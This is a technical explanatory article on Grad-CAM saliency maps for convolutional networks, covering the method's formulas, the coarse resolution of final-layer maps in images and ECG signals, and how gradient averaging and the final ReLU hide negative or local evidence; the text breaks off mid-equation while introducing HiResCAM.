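# Limits of Grad-CAM saliency maps: coarse final-layer resolution and hidden negative evidence

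## How Grad-CAM turns gradients into a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) explains the output of a convolutional neural network, which classifies images, heart recordings and other signals by passing them through a stack of small filters. For one input and one class, it produces a heatmap over the input whose bright areas mark the places that raised the network's score for that class. The method needs no special architecture or retraining, only one forward run of the network and part of a backward run. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for photographs, and engineers and medical researchers now also use it on one-dimensional signals.

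Grad-CAM loses information at identifiable steps of its calculation. It usually works on a coarse internal grid, gives each feature map a single weight, and removes every negative value before display. A heatmap can therefore look decisive while omitting a feature's exact position or all the evidence in the input against the class.

### Feature maps, scores and gradients

A convolutional layer slides a filter, which is a small set of learned weights, along its input. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and sums the products. These sums, arranged by position, form a feature map. If a filter responds to steep rises in a heart recording, its feature map has high values where the trace rises steeply and low values elsewhere. A layer has many filters, often hundreds, and each produces its own feature map.

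Each filter combines all channels of its input. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, nine each for red, green and blue, but produces only one value per position (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*).

After a convolution, most of these networks apply a ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, stacked layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The ReLU is also useful for Grad-CAM because it leaves no negative numbers in the feature maps, so whether a feature counts for or against a class depends only on the sign of its weight.

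For each class, the network computes a raw number called the class score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, but Grad-CAM starts from the score itself. The gradient of the score with respect to a value inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that value rises slightly and the rest of its layer stays fixed. If the gradient is +1, a small increase in the value raises the score by the same amount, and if it is −1, the score falls by that amount. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all these gradients in one backward pass.

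Deeper feature maps tend to have fewer cells, because filters can move in strides of several positions and pooling layers merge neighbouring values. The grid step is the distance in the input, in pixels or samples, between neighbouring cells of a feature map. The receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect one cell. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives both from the filter sizes and strides. For example, after three successive convolutions with filters 8, 5 and 3 samples long, the grid step is 1 sample and the receptive field is 14 samples if each filter moves one position at a time. If each moves two positions at a time, the grid step is 8 samples and the receptive field is 24.

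### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM developed from class activation mapping (CAM), a method for image classifiers that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues proposed in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). Convolutional layers preserve the spatial arrangement of the input, but many classifiers of the time ended in fully connected layers, which lose it. In those layers, every output depends on every value of the last feature maps through a separate weight. Zhou and colleagues replaced them with global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions, followed by a single linear layer.

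Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in the map, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the bias, a constant that does not depend on the input, the class score is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \Big).$$

The second form only changes the order of addition, but it makes the method possible. The bracket holds one number for each position, and the class activation map is the grid of those numbers:

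$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The average of the map over the grid is exactly the class score. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum, without the factor $1/Z$, so in their version the cells add up to the score. CAM therefore shows exactly how much each cell of the last convolutional layer contributed to the score, positively or negatively. Enlarging the map to the size of the image gives the heatmap.

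The method requires a network with only pooling and one linear layer between the last feature maps and the class score. Networks with more layers there have to be rebuilt. For AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, three well-known image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues removed the final layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, and trained the result further on 1.3 million images. Most of the networks lost one or two percentage points of accuracy. AlexNet lost more. Its top-1 error (the share of images for which the first guess is wrong) rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

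CAM also works on time series, where each position has one index instead of two. Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, built a classifier from three convolutional blocks with the filter lengths 8, 5 and 3 used above. It had no strides or local pooling, so the map had one value for every time step of the input. On one dataset of simple curve shapes, the map for the first class peaked at a sharp drop, while the map for another class was highest along a plateau in the middle of the series.

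### The steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the architectural condition by computing the weights from gradients. Their method works on any network with a convolutional layer, whatever comes after that layer, and can explain any differentiable output, such as the probability of a word in an image caption.

The user first chooses a layer, usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju and colleagues expected late layers to offer the best compromise between representing whole objects or their parts and preserving their position. A forward pass then produces that layer's feature maps $A^k$ and the class scores.

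The backward pass then starts from the chosen class's score $y^c$ alone and stops at the chosen layer. It gives every cell of every feature map its own gradient, $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.

Grad-CAM does not use these gradients cell by cell. It averages them over all positions in a feature map, which leaves one number per map, the channel weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

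A positive channel weight means that, on average over positions, more of this feature would raise the class score. The weighted sum of the feature maps is the signed map, and a final ReLU turns it into the Grad-CAM map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \max\big(0,\, M^c_{ij}\big).$$

Selvaraju and colleagues used this last ReLU to keep only the features with a positive influence on the class. In their tests, the boxes they drew from the maps were less accurate without it.

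The result still has the size of the feature map, which is 14 × 14 cells for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in a shorter paper also titled *Grad-CAM*, normalise the map for display, commonly to a range from 0 to 1. Normalising gives the strongest cell the brightest colour however much or little it added to the score, so the same colour in two heatmaps may represent different contributions.

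For a one-dimensional signal the grid becomes a row of $T'$ time steps, and the formulas lose an index:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_t}, \qquad L^c_t = \max\Big(0,\, \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_t\Big).$$

*LiteInception* (2026), on fault diagnosis in light aircraft, uses this form and then stretches the row from $T'$ steps to the original length $T$. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) does the same with brain recordings in a study of depression, interpolating linearly back to 400 samples. *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (2025) applies the method to PhaseNet, a network that detects small earthquakes in ground-motion recordings.

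When a signal has several channels, each filter spans all of them, so the feature map has a time axis but no channel axis. Colour images lose their channel axis in the same way, but it rarely matters there. In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), a study of a heart-rhythm disorder, the input had twelve leads, each recording the heart from a different angle, and the Grad-CAM map had one value per time step for all twelve together. A cardiologist could see when something mattered but not in which lead. When the same study joined the leads end to end into one long series, the feature map matched the input in size and each lead got its own values.

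### Where Grad-CAM and CAM coincide

In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the two methods give the same map before the ReLU, up to a constant. Differentiating the class score of such a network with respect to a single cell gives

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $i$ or $j$, so every cell of map $k$ has the same gradient. The average gradient is therefore $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k / Z$, and the signed map is the class activation map divided by $Z$. Rescaling the map for display removes the factor $1/Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues equate $\alpha^c_k$ and $w^c_k$ in their main text and derive the factor in an appendix. With sum pooling, as Zhou and colleagues write it, the factor does not appear.

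Averaging the gradients therefore loses no information in this architecture, because the gradient is the same at every cell of a given feature map. As in CAM, the cells of the signed map add up to the class score without the bias. Neither property is guaranteed if the network has further nonlinear layers between the feature maps and the score, because the gradient can then differ from one cell to the next.

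### An example over four time steps

Suppose the last convolutional layer of a small signal classifier has two feature maps, each four time steps long. The first responds to a sharp peak, which is evidence for the class. The second responds to a slow drift, which is evidence against it. As in CAM, the network pools each map and takes a weighted sum of the results, so the gradient of the class score is constant along each map, +1 for map 1 and −1 for map 2.

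| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 (gradient +1) | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Map 2 (gradient −1) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Signed map | 0 | 6 | −1 | −4 | 1 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The channel weights are the average gradients, +1 and −1. The signed map is 2 − 3 = −1 at step 3 and 0 − 4 = −4 at step 4. Its sum equals the class score without the bias, 8 − 7 = 1. After the ReLU, the map is [0, 6, 0, 0], and rescaling changes the 6 to 1. The viewer sees one bright patch at step 2, although steps 3 and 4 cancel five of the six points that step 2 adds to the score.

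### Localisation and faithfulness

Selvaraju and colleagues supported the method with two easily confused kinds of measurement. A localisation test compared maps with human annotations of where the object is. The other kind measured faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the network computed, whether or not it matches what a person would mark.

The Grad-CAM paper tested localisation on ILSVRC, an annual competition using ImageNet photographs. Each predicted box enclosed the largest connected region of cells above 15% of the map's maximum, and was compared with the annotated box. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on its rebuilt version of the network. CAM did better on the top-5 measure, which allows five guesses at the class, with an error of 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

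Grad-CAM's narrow top-1 win is weak evidence about the quality of its maps, because the test counts an answer as correct only if both the class label and the box are right. The unmodified VGG-16 used with Grad-CAM labelled 69.6% of the images correctly, and the rebuilt one used with CAM labelled 66.6% correctly. Dividing each method's top-1 score by its share of correct labels gives the accuracy of the boxes on correctly labelled images, which was about 62.5% for Grad-CAM and 64.3% for CAM. The CAM figure matches the one Zhou and colleagues had published, and they had cut their maps at 20%, so the two methods' boxes came from slightly different procedures. Grad-CAM's advantage was that it could use the more accurate classifier without modifying it.

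Selvaraju and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing each heatmap with the network's own response to occlusion. They masked one patch of the image at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and checked whether the patches that changed it most were also the brightest in the heatmap. Over 2,510 images from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Guided backpropagation, a backward pass that discards negative gradients at every ReLU and yields a map at input resolution, reached 0.168. Multiplying its map by Grad-CAM's, a combination the paper names Guided Grad-CAM, gave 0.261.

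A correlation of 0.254 is weak, given that 1 is perfect agreement. It is enough to rank Grad-CAM above the alternatives of 2016, but not to call its maps accurate. The reference is also biased, because masking whole patches produces a smooth, blurry map, which may suit a coarse method better than one with pixel-level detail.

The two properties differ most clearly when a network relies on the wrong feature. In lecture notes written largely with an AI model, Birchfield describes training a small network to tell cats from cars after adding a white square to the top-left corner of every car image in the training set. The network reached 98.0% accuracy on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it. The peak of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the square on every marked image, compared with none for a second network trained without the square. A localisation test would count a peak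 in that corner as a miss whenever the car was elsewhere in the image, even though the peak correctly identified what the network was using.

On clean images, which had no square, the first network's peak still landed in the same corner 92% of the time. This result is hard to interpret because the empty corner might have influenced the score, or the bright cell might be an artefact of how the map weights its features. Birchfield takes it as a sign that Grad-CAM reliably detects shortcuts, but telling the two explanations apart would take a perturbation test, which changes the highlighted part of the input and measures the effect on the output.

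## Why the last convolutional layer gives coarse positions in space and time

The last convolutional layer gives uncertain positions for two separate reasons. First, a large grid step leaves few places where a peak can fall. Second, the receptive field is usually much wider than the grid step, and we can't tell from a high value which part of the field caused it. A network can have a fine grid and still have a wide receptive field. Enlarging the finished map does not reduce either source of uncertainty.

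### Calculating the grid step and the receptive field

Both quantities follow from the widths and strides of the layers, counting each pooling layer as a layer of its own. Let layer $l$ have width $k_l$ and move $s_l$ positions at a time. Write $j_l$ for its grid step and $r_l$ for its receptive field, both in samples or pixels of the input. The input itself has $j_0 = 1$ and $r_0 = 1$, and each layer then gives

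$$j_l = j_{l-1}\, s_l, \qquad r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, j_{l-1}.$$

Strides multiply, so the grid step grows quickly in a network with several pooling layers. Each layer adds to the receptive field in proportion to the grid step already reached. A filter of width 7 adds 6 samples at the input and 384 samples once the grid step is 64. Some networks also use dilation, which spaces the weights of a filter $d_l$ positions apart. This replaces $k_l - 1$ with $d_l(k_l - 1)$ and widens the receptive field without changing the grid.

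A related formula gives the position of the cells. Layers often add zeros at the ends of their input to keep the output from shrinking. If layer $l$ adds $p_l$ zeros at the start, the centre of its first cell lies at

$$c_l = c_{l-1} + \Big(\frac{k_l - 1}{2} - p_l\Big)\, j_{l-1},$$

with $c_0 = 0$ for the first sample, and the other cells follow at intervals of $j_l$.

### Photographs

On an image 224 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14 × 14 grid with cells 16 pixels apart, because it follows four pooling layers of stride 2. A fifth pooling layer then reduces the grid to 7 × 7, so a map taken after it has cells 32 pixels apart. ResNets, a later family of image classifiers, already have a 7 × 7 grid at their last convolutional layer.

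The receptive field is far larger than the grid step. In VGG-16, whose filters are all 3 pixels wide, the receptive field of the last convolutional layer is 196 pixels wide. A cell in the middle of the map can therefore depend on about three-quarters of the image's area, although its place in the grid corresponds to a square of only 16 × 16 pixels.

Those pixels do not all contribute equally to the cell. If two successive filters have width 3 and equal weights, the five inputs to the resulting cell contribute in the ratio 1:2:3:2:1, because the middle input reaches the cell by three routes and the outermost inputs by one each. Training changes the weights, but in a deep stack the central pixels usually still contribute most. The receptive field therefore sets the maximum distance between a cell and the pixels that influence it, and the typical distance is shorter.

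### A ten-second heart recording

The same calculation works for signals. A ten-second heart recording at 500 samples per second has 5,000 samples. A network might process it in four blocks, each with a convolution of width 7 and stride 1, with three zeros added at each end, followed by a pooling layer of width 4 and stride 4.

The first convolution has a receptive field of 1 + 6 = 7 samples. Pooling increases the receptive field to 7 + 3 = 10 samples and the grid step to 4 samples, so the second convolution adds 6 × 4 = 24 samples, for a total of 34. Repeating these steps gives the following values at the four convolution outputs.

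| Convolution | Cells | Grid step | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 5,000 | 1 sample (0.002 s) | 7 samples (0.014 s) |
| Block 2 | 1,250 | 4 samples (0.008 s) | 34 samples (0.068 s) |
| Block 3 | 312 | 16 samples (0.032 s) | 142 samples (0.284 s) |
| Block 4 | 78 | 64 samples (0.128 s) | 574 samples (1.148 s) |

A Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer has 78 values for ten seconds of signal. The values are 0.13 s apart, and each depends on 1.15 s of the signal.

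The events a cardiologist looks for are shorter than that. The QRS complex, the sharp spike that accompanies the contraction of the heart's main chambers, normally lasts about 0.1 s, which is less than one grid step and less than a tenth of the receptive field. At 60 beats per minute, each cell's receptive field covers more than a whole heartbeat. A single QRS complex of 50 samples falls within the receptive fields of nine or ten cells and can raise any of them. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* used only a 200 ms window around the QRS complex as the network's input. Such a window would span one or two cells in the last layer of the four-block network.

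The coarse resolution matters when two nearby events support the same diagnosis for different reasons. *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives two signs of atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, in the raw trace. The intervals between QRS complexes become irregular, and the P wave, a small bump before each complex, disappears. The P wave normally starts 0.12 to 0.20 s before the QRS complex, which is one or two cells earlier in the example. A bright cell near a heartbeat is therefore compatible with either sign.

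The third block would separate the two events much better, with a grid step of 0.03 s and a receptive field of 0.28 s. The loss of position therefore comes from using the last layer, though there are reasons unrelated to position for choosing it.

### What interpolation adds

Heatmaps rarely look like 78 cells or a 14 × 14 grid, because software stretches them to the size of the input. Linear interpolation computes each intermediate value from the two nearest cells. At a fraction $u$ of the way from cell $n$ to cell $n+1$, the displayed value is

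$$L(u) = (1-u)\,L_n + u\,L_{n+1}.$$

The 5,000 displayed values are therefore all computed from the original 78 and add no information about the signal. A value interpolated between two cells cannot exceed the larger of the two cells' values, so a peak in the stretched map always falls on the centre of a cell. Bilinear interpolation, the version for images, has the same property.

With 64 samples between cells, interpolation turns the four-step map [0, 6, 0, 0] from the earlier example into a triangle that rises for 64 samples and falls for 64. The triangle has the same shape whether the network responded to a click of ten samples or a swell lasting half a second. Its smooth slopes come from the interpolation, so they don't show that importance fades gradually on either side of the peak. Drawing the cells as plain blocks would look worse but would show the map's resolution more accurately.

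A spline is a smooth curve fitted through the cell values, and its maximum can fall between two cells. That position looks more precise than the grid allows, but it depends on the type of curve as well as on the cell values.

Interpolation can also shift the heatmap slightly. Some software stretches a map by placing the first cell on the first sample of the recording and the last cell on the last sample. In the four-block network, the centre of the first cell in the last layer is 31.5 samples after the start, and the centre of the last cell, the 78th, is 39.5 samples before the end. The stretched heatmap is therefore 0.06 s too early at the beginning and 0.08 s too late at the end, with almost no error in the middle. Placing each cell at its calculated centre avoids the shift.

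### Why a peak can miss its cause

Even with correct alignment, a peak may not sit over the samples that caused it. In the four-block network, the cause can lie up to 287 samples (0.57 s) before or after the centre of the peak's cell.

Training often does nothing to reduce this distance. Suppose the four-block network uses average pooling and then averages its last feature maps over time. One filter in the last convolution responds to a spike through the middle of its seven weights. If that weight moves to the end of the filter, the feature map keeps the same values but shifts by three cells. Its average and the class score stay the same, apart from effects at the ends of the recording. The heatmap, however, moves by 192 samples, or 0.38 s, so two networks can give the same score in response to the same spike while their heatmaps point to different times.

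Some features also have no single position. A filter that detects an unusually long gap between heartbeats needs both beats within its receptive field, and its response may appear anywhere between them. The heatmap might then be brightest over a flat part of the trace, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network relied on noise rather than on the two spikes on either side.

The way a network pads its input can produce a consistent delay. Causal padding, which is used in systems that have to run in real time, adds all the zeros at the start, so each output depends only on the present and the past. In the four-block network, it would move the centre of every receptive field in the last layer 255 samples earlier. Software that ignored this and stretched the map in the usual way would show each response about half a second late.

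### Networks without pooling

The fully convolutional network of Wang and colleagues keeps a grid step of one sample, so the map needs no interpolation and has no error from a coarse grid. Each value still depends on 14 samples, so a spike one sample wide can raise 14 neighbouring values.

At 500 samples per second, fourteen samples last 0.03 s, short enough to isolate a QRS complex. Other networks of this kind have much wider receptive fields. In *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification*, Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2024) report widths of 40 samples for a ResNet adapted to time series, 114 for their own small network LITE, and 235 for Inception, which applies filters of several lengths in parallel. At the same sampling rate, 235 samples last 0.47 s. Neighbouring values in an Inception map therefore depend on almost the same half-second of signal, even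 though the map has one value per sample and looks as detailed as the signal.

A wide receptive field is useful for classification. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues treat a short one as a limitation because the receptive field must cover a long pattern for the network to recognise it, and they recommend longer filters or more layers for longer series. Removing a network's pooling layers and then restoring its receptive field with longer filters or more layers would give a finer grid with much the same blur.

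The Wolff-Parkinson-White study compared three arrangements of the same twelve-lead recordings. When the leads were joined end to end, the filters moved more than one sample at a time, so the map was shorter than the input and had to be interpolated. The study noted that this could lose fine detail about the network's decision. For its explanations, it used a network that treated the recording as an image of 200 time steps by 12 leads, with a stride of 1, which gave a separate value for each lead at every millisecond. This network's accuracy was 95.03%, slightly below the 95.48% of the network that merged the leads and above the 91.98% of the one that joined them.

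Even on this complete grid, Grad-CAM highlighted broad areas that covered several leads. The study attributes them to the disorder, which alters the overall activation of the heart's main chambers. The receptive field may also have contributed, because square filters mix neighbouring time steps and leads at every layer. Guided backpropagation highlighted particular leads more sharply in the same network.

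### The case for the last layer

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its features are the most specific to a class. Filters near the input respond to edges in a photograph or slopes in a signal, which occur in every class. Later filters combine these into parts of objects, such as a face or a wheel. A map of edges can therefore be sharp without showing much about why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

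"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" computes maps for the class "tiger cat" at successive depths of VGG-16 and AlexNet. The deepest layers generally gave the best-looking maps, and localisation became steadily worse towards the input. The paper attributes this to the small receptive fields of shallow layers, which respond to local features that matter mainly to the next layers. On this account, the wide receptive fields of deep layers blur the map but also let those layers detect recognisable parts of a cat.

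Repeating the comparison on a 200-layer ResNet gave correct maps for the cat and the dog in one picture at the last convolutional layer and throughout the last group of layers, which share one grid. In earlier groups with finer grids, the maps no longer highlighted the right animal. Most neighbouring layers gave similar maps, and the large changes came where the network reduced its resolution. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved in the same way. In these networks, the maps therefore become specific to the class at the same steps that coarsen the grid.

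This evidence consists of example images judged by eye, without a localisation score for each layer. It also covers only Grad-CAM's way of weighting feature maps, so it does not prove that early layers lack useful information about position. Methods such as LayerCAM and RefineCAM try to recover that information with different calculations.

Selvaraju and colleagues also found cases where the last layer was too coarse. They used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for training a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, on the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset. In one example, the maps did not highlight some very thin bicycles. The suggested reason is the 14 × 14 grid, where a bicycle tube a few pixels wide fills only a small part of each cell.

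That explanation is plausible but untested. In another failed example, the map highlighted two people's faces but not their clothes, which are large enough to show up on a coarse grid. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that the faces were more useful for recognising a person. A network might likewise recognise a bicycle from its surroundings or from one distinctive part. Small size alone does not make the method fail, since their maps for an image-captioning network based on VGG-16 highlighted every kite in a picture of people flying kites. A coarse grid can show roughly where a small object is, but it cannot trace a thin one.

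The last layer is also the wrong choice in some newer networks. Self-attention replaces the value at each position with a weighted average over all positions, so after one such layer every cell can depend on the entire recording. *A Hybrid CNN--State-Space--Attention Backbone with Joint-Embedding Predictive Pretraining for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2026) describes a heart-recording classifier that ends with self-attention layers. Its saliency map comes from the stage before them, which the paper identifies as the last stage with features still localised in time. The paper uses Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, but the same reasoning applies to Grad-CAM.

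### Changing the network to get a finer map

If pooling makes the grid too coarse, a researcher can remove some of the pooling. Terrier (2020), in *Gait recognition via deep learning of the center-of-pressure trajectory*, did this with a network that identified people by how they walk. Thirty-six adults walked on a treadmill that recorded how the centre of pressure moved under their feet. Each input had 80 samples and covered two full gait cycles, or four steps. The best network correctly identified the walker in 99.9% of the test segments, which came from 30 of the adults.

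Terrier used class activation mapping to find out which moments identified a walker. The map had only six time points, about one for every 13 samples or one and a half per step. That was too few to separate standing on one foot from the moment when the weight passes to the other. To get a finer map, Terrier removed the last max-pooling layer and replaced the last convolutional layers. The new map had 20 points, one for every four samples and five for every step. Spline interpolation then expanded the map to the original 80 samples.

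The finer map explains an altered version of the network. Terrier fitted this version on 24 segments from the six walkers whose data the original network had never processed, then computed maps for 30 further segments. The altered network classified all 30 correctly, so it had clearly learned something useful about those six people. Its maps do not show whether the original network relied on the same moments for its 30 walkers.

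Building the finer grid into the network from the start avoids this problem. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, compared I3D with another type of network for recognising actions in video. I3D normally reduces the time axis to an eighth of its original length by its last module. On one dataset, clips of up to almost ten seconds entered the network as 16 frames, which would have left two time steps in the Grad-CAM map. They reduced the strides in two early layers so that half the frames remained, giving eight time steps, and trained this version from scratch.

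Mänttäri and colleagues thus made their maps from the same network whose behaviour they studied. Its accuracy was comparable to that of another I3D trained from scratch on the same data, so the finer grid did not obviously hurt performance. This solution requires training the network, so it does not help a hospital or manufacturer that wants to explain a classifier already in use.

### Signals with several channels

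A finer time axis does not show which channel of a signal mattered, because the feature maps still have no axis for the input channels. Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022), in *dCAM*, show this with sensor recordings of two badminton strokes, the smash and the clear. For each stroke, class activation mapping marked the same window of time on every channel. A viewer could find the important moment but not which aspect of the movement distinguished the two strokes.

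Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues applied class activation mapping to rehabilitation exercises recorded as the three-dimensional positions of 18 joints, or 54 channels. The map gave one value for the entire skeleton at each time step, with no separate values for the arms and legs.

Processing each channel separately would keep the rows apart. Boniol and colleagues object that such a network cannot learn a feature that depends on several channels, for example one sensor rising while another falls. Their method, also called dCAM, arranges the input so that the filters process all the channels together in different orders. It then combines the results from many orders to estimate which channel mattered at which time. It requires a network with this input arrangement and global average pooling, so this remedy also has to be in place before training.

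### Measuring the timing error

The receptive field limits how far a peak can be from its cause. Measuring the actual distance requires signals in which the time of the cause is known. MathWorks' *Interpret Deep Learning Time-Series Classifications Using Grad-CAM*, a software tutorial, comes close to such an experiment. It adds a fault to 10% of a set of artificial three-channel waveforms by raising the signal for 4 to 20 time steps at a random place. A small network trained to distinguish normal signals from faulty ones classifies 98% of the validation signals correctly.

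The conditions favour Grad-CAM. The network has no pooling, and its two convolutions of width 3 give a receptive field of five time steps, although the normalisation layers also use averages over the whole sequence. Grad-CAM produces one value per time step, shared by all channels, which does no harm here because the fault affects all three channels at once. The convolutions use causal padding, so they can respond to the fault up to four steps after it ends, but not before it begins.

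MathWorks marks the true start and end of the fault with dashed lines and judges by eye that the map matches them. In faulty signals that the network misclassified as normal, the bright area covered only part of the fault. The tutorial stores the exact location of every fault, so a few more lines of code could have measured the distance from each peak to the fault and averaged it over the validation set. Repeating the test with pooling layers would show how fast that distance grows with the grid step.

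This kind of measurement would be useful for heart recordings, where the grid can be coarse. The network of Li and colleagues reduces 2,500 samples at 250 per second to 157 cells, so a map taken from those cells would have one value for every 16 samples, or about 0.064 s. The timing uncertainty may be larger than this step, because the network repeatedly mixes its time features with features from a spectrogram computed over one-second windows. In the Wolff-Parkinson-White study, the expert who had generated the artificial recordings inspected the maps visually. The hybrid ECG study of 2026 presents its maps as qualitative support only.

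Annotated heartbeats would make it easy to measure how far a map's peak falls from the QRS complex, but the result would be harder to interpret than with planted faults. If the peak is 0.2 s away, the map may be displaced, or the network may have used the P wave. In the MathWorks data, the fault is the only systematic difference between the two classes, so an accurate network has to rely on it in some form. Some ambiguity remains because the network could respond to the sudden jumps at the edges of the fault and ignore its middle.

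## What is lost when gradients are averaged over positions

A coarse grid makes a peak's position uncertain. Grad-CAM's averaging step can separately give a cell the wrong value or the wrong sign, whatever the grid's resolution. If later layers weight the same feature differently at different positions, averaging the gradients removes that difference.

### A feature that counts both for and against the class

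Suppose the last convolutional layer has a single feature map with four time steps, and the class score is a weighted sum of the four values, with no bias. The gradient at each step then equals that step's weight.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gradient | +1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM, with channel weight 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
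| Gradient × feature map at each step | 0 | 9 | −3 | 0 | 6 |

The average gradient is 4/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM returns the feature map unchanged and gives steps 2 and 3 equal support. But step 2 adds 9 to the score and step 3 subtracts 3, so setting step 3 to zero would raise the score from 6 to 9.

The inhibition at step 3 appears as support before Grad-CAM applies its ReLU. Leaving out the ReLU would not recover the inhibition, because the signed map has no negative values. Checking that the map adds up to the class score would not help either, because both versions add up to 6 here.

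The average also includes positions where the feature is absent. If the gradient at step 4 were −7 instead of +1, the score would stay the same because the feature map is zero there, but the channel weight would fall from 1 to −1. The signed map would become [0, −3, −3, 0], and the ReLU would leave a blank heatmap even though step 2 still adds 9 to the score.

On a larger grid, averaging can also hide a strong local effect. Suppose a feature has a gradient of +14 at one cell of a 14 × 14 grid and zero at the other 195. Its channel weight is 14/196, or about 0.07. A background feature with a gradient of +0.1 at every cell gets a larger weight. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on such methods, lists missed local evidence and the coarse grid among Grad-CAM's limitations.

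### When one weight per feature map is exact

Averaging loses nothing in the networks where Grad-CAM coincides with CAM, and the same holds if several more layers follow the global average pooling. Write $a_k$ for the average of feature map $k$ and $F$ for everything after the pooling, so that $y^c = F(a_1, \dots, a_K)$. Then

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}.$$

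Many standard image classifiers, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, use global average pooling, which makes the gradient the same at every cell of a map in their last convolutional layer. Averaging is therefore harmless there. At earlier layers the gradients generally vary from cell to cell, because further convolutions and ReLUs come before the pooling.

*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a network that assigns each of its last feature maps to one class. The gradient is a positive constant for the chosen class's maps and zero for the others, so Grad-CAM reduces to the plain average of the chosen class's maps.

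This property can also make a comparison of explanation methods uninformative. In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) converted malicious programs into eight kinds of image and trained the network MobileNetV2 to recognise 17 malware families. They compared Grad-CAM maps with maps from HiResCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each position, to find out whether HiResCAM gave better results. Their network averages each of its last feature maps before two dense (fully connected) layers, so the two methods must give the same map at the last convolutional layer, whatever the images contain.

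Global max pooling, unlike average pooling, passes only the largest value in each map to the next layer. For a feature map [0, 3, 5, 0] with weight 1, the gradients are [0, 0, 1, 0]. Grad-CAM averages them to 1/4, so step 2 appears at 60% of step 3's brightness, although it contributed nothing to the score. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of a prostate-cancer classifier, describes CAM as suitable for networks with either kind of pooling. CAM can produce a map with both, but the map is an exact breakdown of the score only with average pooling.

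The loss can be largest in networks without global pooling, such as VGG-16. Their first dense layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, so a feature can support a class in one place and count against it in another. Grad-CAM cannot show that difference within a single feature map.

### Multiplying gradient and activation position by position

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. Their method multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient and then adds the products across feature maps:

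$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping) improves the values of the map's cells. Despite its name, the map has exactly as many cells as a Grad-CAM map from the same layer. For display, Draelos and Carin apply the same ReLU and rescaling as in Grad-CAM, so negative products like the −3 in the example disappear from the final picture, though they remain in the map before the ReLU.

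The method comes with a proof for networks in which one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the class score is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij},$$

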